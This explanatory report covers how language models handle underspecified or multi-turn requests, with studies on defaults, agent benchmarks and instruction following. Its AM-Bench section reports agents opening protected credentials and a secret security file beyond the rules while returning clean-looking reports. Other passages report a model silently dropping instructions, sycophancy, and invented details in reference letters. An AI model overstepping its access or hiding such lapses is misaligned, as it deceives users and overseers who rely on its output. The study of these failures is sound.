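# How reliable language-model output is when context or skill is lacking: repetition, missed intent, confident errors and human review

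## What the model is given and how it answers

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models, and people use them to draft letters, answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks. The quality of an answer depends on the model, on what the user tells it, and on whether the user can distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

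A professor might type "Write a reference letter for my student" and nothing else. The request leaves out the student's name, what the student has done and what the student is applying for. A colleague would reply with questions. An AI assistant may also ask questions, or leave blanks for the professor to fill, but it can just as easily return a complete and fluent letter.

### From prompt to text

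The text the professor types is the prompt. Software first cuts it into tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, estimate that 1,000 English words make about 1,300 tokens. The model then takes all the tokens so far and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling step draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The calculation and the draw repeat on the longer text until the draw produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

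Suppose the letter has reached "She is a very" and only three words can follow: "diligent" at 60%, "bright" at 30% and "kind" at 10%. Over many runs, the letter will call her diligent about six times in ten. A setting called temperature, T, changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. Low temperatures favor the most probable word, and high temperatures make the others more likely. Because the model draws each word at random from these odds, the same prompt can produce different letters, and an early draw affects everything after it. Once "diligent" is in the text, a sentence about long evenings in the laboratory becomes more probable, whether or not she spent any there.

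A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet, and found that it had settled on "rabbit" as the closing word before it began the line. When researchers suppressed that word internally, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

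The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and picks up what reference letters usually look like. Fine-tuning, typically with human ratings of the model's answers, then trains it to follow instructions and sound helpful. Sharpton and colleagues note that a side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, suspect that this later training also explains formatting habits, such as opening with an unrequested short summary. Such a habit is a default, meaning what a model does on a point the prompt doesn't cover.

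### What the model can read

The model answers from its context: the developer's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any files or retrieved documents. The context window limits how much text this can include. Sharpton and colleagues explain that models cannot access anything beyond the window and use long inputs unevenly even within it. Most assistants now have tools that add to the context, such as web search and a memory that carries over between sessions. For the professor's letter, a search might find a graduate school's instructions to referees or the student's own web page, but not how the student behaved when an experiment failed, which only the professor knows and has not written down.

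The procedure does not stop when information is missing. Even with little context, the probabilities sum to one and some token is the most likely. Anthropic writes that in training, models are "always supposed to give a guess for the next word". A question or a refusal is also text, so a question such as "Which program is this for?" appears only if training has made it a likely enough continuation.

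Later training does achieve this up to a point. Anthropic's researchers found a circuit in Claude that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. Recognizing a familiar name switches the circuit off. Claude answered a question about Michael Jordan but declined one about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude asserted, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. But this circuit responds to unfamiliar names in factual questions, and it is far from obvious that anything similar would activate when a user requests a letter and leaves a requirement out of the prompt.

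### How people handle the same gap

The colleague asks questions because human conversation relies on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that two people share and know they share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account, in which a speaker who utters a sentence has only presented it, and contributes something once the listener gives evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that he had not managed to ask his question until this clarification was complete.

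How much understanding is enough depends on the purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back word for word more than 70% of the time, but people don't do this with gossip. People also try to minimize their combined effort, and it often takes less work overall to say something rough and let the listener help than to compose a perfect sentence alone. On this view, the professor's one-line request is a good opening to a colleague, who will ask for the rest, rather than a careless one.

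Listeners often signal that they need clarification. In 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) found 2,053 places where a listener signaled trouble and the speaker fixed it, about one every 1.4 minutes. Some listeners said only "Huh?", while others asked "Who?" or offered a guess, such as "She had a boy?" People tended to choose the most specific form they could. Repair looks rarer when counted by turns. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count from British transcripts in which 418 of 11,800 turns, about 3.5%, involved a breakdown that led to a request for clarification. The two figures are compatible because people take many short turns in a minute.

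Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) observe in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* that when an assistant's one-shot answer falls short, the user has to do most of the repair. Earlier research summarized in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that models make far fewer attempts to establish understanding than people do, and tend to proceed as if common ground already existed.

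Brennan has since helped to test this directly. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), one partner described 12 baskets in order by typed chat, and the other picked them out from a set of 16. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets. Human pairs rose from 80% accuracy to over 90% and used fewer words each round, settling on private labels such as "scary rodent". When GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. When two copies of GPT-5.2 worked together, accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. The model had the full dialogue in its context throughout, so missing dialogue cannot explain the decline.

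The researchers ran GPT-5.2 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off to keep replies quick. In follow-up runs with reasoning on, two copies of the model scored between 83% and 100% in every round, which suggests that turning reasoning off accounts for a good part of the falling accuracy, though there were at most two such runs per setting. The descriptions stayed as long-winded as before, so the finding that the models didn't shorten their descriptions over time, as the human pairs did, is sturdier than the finding that their accuracy fell.

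### Ambiguous and missing requirements

Yang and colleagues define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements from a prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". In their example, a developer builds a travel adviser on a language model, using a prompt that sets a friendly tone and rules out bookings but does not mention visas. A user asks for a seven-day itinerary for China in July. Itineraries with and without a visa reminder both fit the prompt, but leaving out the reminder could result in the traveler being stuck at the border.

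In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a request can fall short: ambiguity, where the wording supports several reasonable readings, and missingness, where the requirement is absent. They built their test from 48 tasks for agents, meaning language models that act in several steps with tools such as files or a command line. One task in its full form asks for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with the missing requirement identifies the file but doesn't say what to produce.

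Huang and colleagues remove or make vague three kinds of information: the goal, the context needed to reach it, and the constraints on how the agent may do so. The professor's letter offers an example of each. "A letter for her application" leaves the goal ambiguous, since she might be applying for a job or a degree. The missing context is her record, and a missing constraint might be that she does not want her illness mentioned.

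A careful reader can notice that a phrase on the page is ambiguous, but can spot a missing requirement only by already knowing what a letter or task of that kind needs. In Huang and colleagues' runs, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did.

### Average success and consistent success

Since sampling makes answers vary, one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good. Reliability, meaning how consistently a model succeeds over repeated attempts, therefore needs to be measured separately from its average success rate. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with two systems that each try 30 tasks three times. System A gets every task right once and wrong twice. System B gets ten tasks right all three times and the other twenty wrong every time. Both succeed in 30 of 90 attempts, but someone using System B can learn which tasks to give it, while someone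 using System A can never trust a single answer.

Two further scores show the difference. Pass@3 is the share of tasks with at least one success in three attempts, and pass^3 is the share with success in all three. The table also includes two real cases from AM-Bench, the Codex and NullClaw harnesses, which are programs that manage a model's context and run its tools. Their figures are averages over five models and all six kinds of incomplete request.

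| System | Average success | At least one success in three (pass@3) | Three successes in three (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (invented) | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| System B (invented) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Codex | 22.2% | 36.1% | 9.7% |
| NullClaw | 19.9% | 28.1% | 12.1% |

Codex does better on average and is more likely to succeed at least once, while NullClaw is more likely to succeed every time. Which one is better depends on whether retrying is practical and whether the user would recognize a failure. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between aptitude, a model's performance in its best runs, and unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs.

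Repetition is also an easy way to test a prompt. Sharpton and colleagues suggest running the same prompt a few times, because answers that disagree are a sign of an underspecified task or real uncertainty in the model. Agreement is weaker evidence that the prompt is adequate, because a model with a strong default will fill a gap in the prompt the same way every time, even when the default is wrong.

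### What comes back as a letter

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, made almost the same request as the professor. They asked ChatGPT for a reference letter for Kelly, a female student at UCLA, and another for Joseph, a male student there, giving no other details except that each was 22. ChatGPT praised Kelly's interpersonal skills and her part in group projects. It wrote that Joseph volunteered in the community and joined engineering clubs, and called him a "natural leader".

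Much of this is stock praise that would fit nearly anyone. The clubs and the volunteering are a more serious problem, because the model invented these facts about a particular person in a letter that a professor will sign. The prompts differed only in name and sex, and the details the model added to the two letters followed familiar stereotypes. Wan and colleagues found the same pattern in larger sets of letters.

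That was an early ChatGPT, and Sharpton and colleagues report that newer models increasingly do well with casual or underspecified prompts. A better model can choose a more suitable length and tone for a letter, but it still can't report what Joseph did at the weekend unless it is given that information.

The letter can also be the wrong kind. Suppose the student is a medical graduate seeking a residency, a hospital training post. A warm letter about essays and seminars would suit a master's program, but the residency committee would learn almost nothing from it about her work with patients. The model had to choose a kind of letter, and nothing in the prompt indicated which kind she needed.

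Other requests go wrong similarly. *A guide to prompt design*, written for people who create practice cases for health workers, warns that the prompt "make a diabetes case" could produce a patient with an irrelevant liver disease, or one whose diabetes was controlled in two weeks by diet alone.

Good prose makes such gaps hard to see. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the qualifications of seven residency applicants, taken from their personal statements. Eight faculty members rated the resulting letters alongside real ones, without knowing that a model had written any of them. On a five-point scale, the ChatGPT letters averaged 4.14 and the human letters 3.29. Human letters scored 3.63 for the stronger applicants and 2.85 for the weaker ones, while ChatGPT's scored about the same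 for both, at 4.13 and 4.17. This was a small pilot, and the raters judged the letters, not the applicants, but a reader could not have used the quality of ChatGPT's letters to tell the stronger applicants from the weaker ones.

Faculty who get useful recommendation letters from language models supply what only they know about the student. *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*, a news article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes how the urologist Ronald Rodriguez dictates observations in no particular order, such as that the student spent six months on a project and had insights unusual at that level. The model returns an organized draft in about 30 seconds, and Rodriguez revises it over several rounds and edits the final version.

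The "skill" Rodriguez uses there includes both stating a request well and knowing the subject well enough to judge the answer. A person can have one ability without the other. A professor who knows a student thoroughly may still type a one-line prompt, and an expert at prompting may have no idea whether the letter is true.

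## How models fill in what a request leaves out

When a medical graduate asks a model for a residency letter but leaves out a detail, whether she gets the letter she needs depends on the model's default. If the default suits her, nobody notices the gap in the prompt. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes models as "silently assigning presumptive values" to things they never asked about. These guesses are often the same on every run. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), all ten programs generated for a task behaved alike in between 50.3% and 73.0% of programming tasks with incomplete descriptions.

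### How often the default is right

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They took three jobs that companies already give to language models: travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. For each job they gathered 20 requirements from published prompts, from GPT-4o's suggestions and from errors in sample outputs, keeping those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each test prompt stated only ten of the 20, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Automated checks then recorded which of the 20 each answer met, and agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time.

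Compliance with a requirement was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt omitted it, and 93.1% lower in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. Some requirements therefore hardly need stating, while models often miss others unless the prompt includes them.

Models guessed 70.7% of format requirements, such as avoiding special characters, but 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only in some cases. Warning a traveler about weather that could close a mountain path is conditional, and so is the visa reminder for the trip to China. A likely reason for the gap is that fine-tuning rewards habits that suit almost any answer, whereas a visa reminder is useful only if the trip crosses a border and the traveler's nationality requires a visa.

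Developers tend to write down requirements that models would meet anyway and omit ones that models miss. Models would have met 65.2% of the requirements in published prompts without being told, compared with 21.5% of those found by studying errors in outputs. Only 14.3% of the requirements in the published prompts were conditional. People apparently find it easier to think of a general instruction such as "be friendly and clear" than of the circumstances in which a friendly and clear answer would leave someone stranded at an airport.

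These percentages come from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025. o3-mini, a small reasoning model, guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama did, so current models very likely guess more. Yang and colleagues later found the same overall pattern in health advice and lesson planning, and with the somewhat newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ranking of requirement types should stay accurate for longer than the rates, because a more capable model still has to work out which special circumstances a particular developer cares about.

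### Defaults that change

A model that correctly guesses what a prompt leaves out may stop doing so after an update, even if the prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3 and found that compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. For example, GPT-4o's product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim between the May and August 2024 versions.

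A shop that had never asked for skimmable descriptions had been relying, perhaps without knowing it, on the old model's tendency to produce them, so it would have had no broken instruction to investigate.

Rewording the prompt has a similar effect. Compliance with an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much across prompts as compliance with a stated one, even though the prompts differed only in which other requirements they contained. This variation hardly matters to someone who will read a single letter before sending it, but it does matter to a business that runs one prompt on thousands of customers' requests and reads almost none of the answers.

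### Missing goals, context and constraints

Someone can still correct a wrong default in a letter or an itinerary, but an agent acts on its defaults and may have opened files or changed settings before anyone looks. Huang and colleagues tested agents on the AM-Bench tasks that remove or blur the goal, the context or the constraints. They ran five models (two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses each. With 48 tasks, seven versions of each task and three attempts at each version, this came to 20,160 runs.

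Each run received separate scores for completion and compliance. Completion means the agent produced the required result and carried out the required steps. Compliance means it followed the rules of the full task, including any that the shortened request left out. A run succeeds only if the agent does both.

| What the request lacks | Completed | Kept to the rules | Succeeded | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
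| Nothing (full request) | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

When the request left out the goal, the agents mostly stopped without finishing the work. Some of that is proper behavior, because an agent that has a file but doesn't know what to do with it should ask. The agents asked in 31.8% of these runs, but nobody answered, so the runs counted as incomplete. The user can see that something is wrong, because they get either a question or no usable result.

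Gaps in context also left most tasks unfinished, and they increased token use the most. When a request left it unclear which source to use, agents used about 69% more tokens than with the full request. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents were searching through and comparing possible sources. A user would notice the delay and perhaps the higher cost.

When the constraints were removed from the request, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with the full request, and broke the intended rules in every finished run. One task asks for a draft invitation and three possible times for a meeting with a customer. The full request forbids opening protected profiles and credentials. An agent that opens them can still return three suitable times and a polite invitation, so a user who checks the result will find nothing wrong.

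In a second task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report from a website's access logs 12 times, six with the full request and six with an ambiguous constraint. All 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical, even though the agent had broken the access rules in five of the runs and, in one, had retrieved a security file containing secret material. A user could detect this only from the record of the agent's actions, which someone reading the report has no particular reason to open.

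The zero in the last row overstates how recklessly agents behave. In the meeting task, the version without constraints deletes the prohibition, removes the warnings from the descriptions of the restricted tools, and adds an instruction to use any validation material that seems useful. An agent that opened those files was roughly following the request. The row with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test, because that version of the meeting task kept a warning against secret material. Even in that row, fewer than half of all runs followed the rules.

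The models also ranked differently when requests were incomplete. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full requests but the lowest when averaged over the six kinds of incomplete request, at 17.0% and 13.6%. The smaller DeepSeek V4 model had the highest average, at 24.8%. A ranking based on complete requests is therefore a poor guide for someone who expects to write incomplete ones.

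### What answering the agents' questions could recover

Nobody replied to the agents in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues had to estimate how replies would have affected the results. When an agent asked for information, they replaced the outcome of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. They left the outcomes of runs without a question unchanged.

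Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, from 19.4% to 29.1% when context was missing, and only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. The last gain was small because agents asked questions in only 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints. About 65% of the runs in which they did ask would have succeeded with the replies.

This estimate is generous because it assumes that the user supplies everything that was missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. It also does not count any rule the agent broke before asking. Even under these assumptions, someone who forgets to mention a restriction should not count on the agent to bring it up.

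### Sound answers to a different question

Research questions seem safer, since an agent that only searches and reads cannot do much damage. A deep-research agent runs many searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) began with what people leave out when they use one. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work and rewrote each question until the answer satisfied them.

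This gave 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45% left out the scope, such as a period, a place or a group of patients, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% omitted a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. Some lacked more than one of these. Three people using one tool are a small sample, but the missing terms point to a limit on the advice to "be specific", because a newcomer to a field may not know the term until an answer supplies it.

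Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from nearly 900 benchmark questions. They gave both versions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools, and a separate model judged every answer against the complete question. Removing all three kinds of information lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Removing the scope or the precise terms generally lowered scores more than removing the preferences.

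Part of this loss is unavoidable, because no one can reliably give an answer about children to a question that no longer mentions them. The share of cited documents that supported the claims beside them did not change significantly for the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check (70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu). Vague questions made answers less relevant without increasing hallucination, although DR Tulu's citations were already unreliable.

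One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. DR Tulu's answer to the full question covered 83% of what the judge was looking for. When the question didn't mention tonsillectomy, the answer was mainly about patients who cough up blood from the lungs, and the score fell to 42%. A doctor could check every citation in the second answer, find no problems, and still learn little about tonsillectomy patients.

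Omissions did not always matter. Another question asked how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. When Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe", the answer still discussed those patients and kept its full score. Methotrexate is a treatment for serious cases, so the rest of the question implied the missing words.

The agents' searches suggest how the drift happens. With less detail, the agents took fewer of their search terms from the user's question. More of the terms appeared neither in the question nor in anything the agents had read, so they probably came from training. The agents also jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents this way, but an agent can't learn from documents which patients the user has in mind.

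### The cost of stating everything

The obvious remedy is to put every requirement in the prompt, and sometimes a single sentence is enough to fix a serious problem. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested models on questions that the supplied reference material answered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover. Adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material reduced this to zero. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the same sentence cut the rate from 90% to 6%, but the model then also held back on 7% of the parts the material did cover.

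The more requirements a prompt contains, the more they interfere with one another. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. The drop varied by requirement, and GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3%, though nothing else in the prompt obviously ruled them out.

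Requirements can also conflict with each other. Yang and colleagues found clear conflicts in 11.4% of pairs, meaning that stating one requirement lowered compliance with the other by more than 5%. An explanation of code that a beginner can follow is harder to write if it must also describe every software library involved. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) also identifies tension between instructions as an important reason performance falls as more are added.

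Newer models have the same weakness. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined up to 20 instructions in one prompt and measured the share each model followed.

| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

In one example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and followed the one to answer in JSON, a strict data format. This made it impossible to follow four of the others, including one to write everything in lower case, and the model gave no warning that it had dropped them.

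The table understates how well models would follow a carefully written prompt. Anand and Chattaraj drew their instructions at random, so some combinations were impossible, such as at most 50 words and at least 150. A person writing a prompt would usually catch that. But about 12% of the pairs that could be satisfied together failed more often than their separate success rates would predict, and those conflicts are much harder to spot in advance. Asking a model to first reorganize the list of instructions and say which one takes priority in a conflict raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11 percentage points, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet 4.6.

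Following most instructions is also much easier than following all of them, as *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found across the models it tested. If a model follows each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of 20 rules in about 67% of its answers (0.98^20) and all of 80 rules in about 20%. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules about matters such as word counts and required words. By 80 rules, none of the models produced any answer that followed every rule. For many purposes an answer that follows 78 of 80 rules is fine, depending on which two it breaks.

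### When a vaguer prompt does better

Leaving a requirement out can even improve the answer. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) deleted one constraint at a time from programming problems and tested the code that ten models wrote. Some problems came from HumanEval, a collection of short problems with brief descriptions. The others came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with long descriptions, limits on the values, worked examples and input specifications.

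The deletion lowered the share of correct programs by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval and 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. The drop on LiveCodeBench's contest problems was small partly because repairs offset most of the breakages. For a typical model, the deletion broke about 39 programs and repaired about 29, compared with 24 broken and five repaired on HumanEval. Akli and colleagues also tried replacing precise words with vaguer ones, which repaired almost as many contest programs as it broke. Across both kinds of change, there were 47 contest problems on which at least two models improved and none got worse.

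One contest problem asks for the shortest journey that visits every city on a road network without loops. The right method is to double the total length of the roads and subtract the longest path between any two cities. In the worked example, the roads add up to 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 18 − 7 = 11. The original problem also set an upper limit on the length of a single road, and a model given that limit subtracted the longest single road (4) instead and answered 14. It used the right method when the limit was left out.

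Akli and colleagues think the limit and a remark about very large numbers triggered a memorized shortcut that didn't fit. They read 54 repairs by Claude Sonnet 4 and found two common patterns. The deleted line had apparently led the model to read the input in the wrong format in 39% of the repairs and to choose the wrong algorithm in 35%. These explanations are interpretations after the fact. The study is exploratory, each model wrote only one program per version, and some repairs may be due to luck. The general result also has exceptions. GPT-5-mini, the strongest model on the contest problems, scored four points lower on them when a constraint was removed.

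These findings are consistent if the effect of an omission depends on whether the model can get the missing information elsewhere. In a contest problem, a worked example often implies the deleted rule, so deleting the rule does little harm and may also remove a misleading cue. A short HumanEval description has no such backup, and neither does a request to an agent that omits which files are private or a research question that omits the tonsillectomy. Only the user has the missing information, and a vaguer prompt can only make the result worse. Sensitivity to wording is a separate matter and depends partly on the user's skill.

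The same reasoning applies to long lists of instructions. Adding a requirement helps when the model would otherwise miss it. If the model would have met the requirement anyway, including it adds little and competes with the others.

### Choosing which requirements to state

Suppose the developer of the travel adviser has six candidate requirements, all similar to ones on Yang and colleagues' list. The developer first runs a one-line prompt that mentions none of them on 200 sample requests and counts how often the answers meet each requirement. The counts in this table are invented.

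| Requirement | Requests it applies to | Met when unstated | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | 200 | 99% | Leave out |
| Suggest public transport | 200 | 96% | Leave out |
| Tips for different levels of experience | 100 | 30% | Leave out |
| Weather warnings | 60 | 40% | State |
| Visa and entry rules | 80 | 55% | State |
| Make no bookings or payments | 200 | 100% | State |

The first two requirements need no instruction because the default already meets them. The model misses the tips most often, but an itinerary without them is only slightly less useful, and another line would distract from the more important ones. The visa rule does need an instruction, because if the model includes it only 55% of the time, 36 of the 80 international travelers would get no reminder, and some of them could lose their trip.

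The developer states the ban on bookings even though the model never broke it in the test, because the harm from a payment would not show in the itinerary and the next version of the model may have a different default.

The wording of a requirement also matters. "Mention visas" would produce a vague line in every itinerary, even for domestic trips. With a better instruction, the model would mention visas only for trips that cross a border, and would ask for the traveler's nationality if the request leaves it out. Entry rules depend on nationality, so without it the model would still be guessing.

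After adding the three instructions, the developer runs the 200 requests again and checks all six requirements, because stating one requirement can make the model less likely to meet another. The check is worth repeating whenever the model changes.

This procedure only covers requirements that the developer has thought of. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of outputs, N, that someone must read to have a 95% chance of discovering one that nobody has listed:

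N = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − p)

Here p, the chance that a given output reveals the problem, is the product of the probabilities that the requirement applies, that the model misses it, and that the reader notices. If a requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model misses it half the time and the reader always notices, p is 0.1 and N is about 29. If the reader notices only half of the misses, N rises to about 59. Developers who glance at five or ten outputs will usually miss such a requirement. Conditional requirements, which models guess worst, also turn up least often in a small sample.

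Software can also choose which requirements to include in a prompt. Yang and colleagues started from prompts with 19 requirements and had a program search for the subset that gave the best average compliance with all 20. Compliance rose by 3.8%, and the prompts became 41% to 45% shorter. The program dropped 77% of the format requirements, which models tend to meet by default.

This testing isn't worth the trouble for a single letter, so a rough order of priority has to do. Huang and colleagues advise people who use agents to state the restrictions first, then the result they want, then the material the agent needs, though they have not tested this advice. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that scope and exact terms should come before preferences about presentation. The professor might therefore write that the letter must not mention the student's illness, then that it is for a surgical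 residency, then what the student did on the wards. The tone and layout can be left to the model.

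## How models lose track of what the user wants over a conversation

On many tasks, models do much worse when the user gives the requirements over several messages instead of all at once, even though the models end up with the same information. For example, a professor might ask for a letter and mention only in a second message that it is for a surgical residency. The model then writes its second attempt from a context that still includes the first letter, which may have been about essays and seminars. Adding the missing fact at that point often doesn't fix the answer.

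### One request in five pieces

Laban and colleagues measured this loss by splitting complete requests into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take Jay to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 in five hours.

When the problem is split across several messages, the user first asks only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that the fight is with Jay's sister, that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that the target is 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions melting will divide 60 by 20 and reply "three hours". It then has to discard that answer and recalculate when the user adds the melting rate.

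GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. At each turn it picked the piece that best fitted the conversation, reworded it casually and revealed nothing else. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so a model could try several times.

As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces of each request into one message as a bulleted list. Models did 95.1% as well on these lists as on the original requests, so splitting the requests had removed little information that the models needed.

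The main experiment covered 15 models and 600 requests of six kinds: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. Ten runs for each combination produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance fell from about 90% when models received the complete request at once to 65% when they received it over several turns. The proportional loss, averaged over the six kinds of task, was 39%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models of early 2025, lost about as large a share of their scores as the small Llama 3.1 8B.

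When Laban and colleagues spread each of 31 requests over two to eight messages, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable at every setting, even with only two messages. Translation was an exception. Translations were about as good when a document arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived whole, probably because a new sentence rarely forces the translator to revise the earlier ones. In a math problem about making snowballs, by contrast, learning that some of them melt changes the whole answer.

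### Best runs and worst runs

Laban and colleagues ran every request ten times. They defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores on a request, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When a request came in several messages instead of one, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same request then differed by about 50 points.

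These measures are coarse when an answer is either right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in two to eight of its ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If it drops from ten successes to three, its aptitude by this definition is unchanged, though a user who asks only once is much more likely to get a wrong answer. The split is still informative because it means that few problems became unsolvable, and that models solved the same problem in some conversations but not in others.

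Setting the temperature to zero made answers far more consistent in single-message conversations, but over several turns, good and bad runs were still around 30 points apart, even when both the tested model and the simulated user had a temperature of zero.

### Four proposed causes and two repairs

Laban and colleagues propose four causes. Models offer complete solutions too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They then rely on those attempts, so later answers get longer as they patch earlier ones. They give the first and last messages too much weight and neglect those in the middle. They also write long replies, which add more of their own assumptions to the context. The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the other models did and performed no better.

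If a model has merely overlooked something the user said, repeating it should help. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on four of the tasks.

| How the model receives the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces, in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
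| One piece per turn, then everything again at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the performance GPT-4o had lost. Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn recovered less than a fifth for GPT-4o and about three tenths for GPT-4o-mini. Restating everything at the end works better but is less practical, because users seldom know which message will be their last.

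In the bottom row, the final message contains everything in the bulleted list, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than it does with the list alone. The only difference is the conversation that came before, so something in the earlier turns must lower the score even when the final message restates everything.

### The intent-mismatch account

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models lose track of what users want because of a gap between what users express and what models infer. They consider an early guess a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasion. The trouble starts, they say, when the user next sends a fragment meant as a correction or an addition and the model treats it as approval of the guess.

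They divide success into two parts. If C is the context, I the user's intent and R the response, then

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C),

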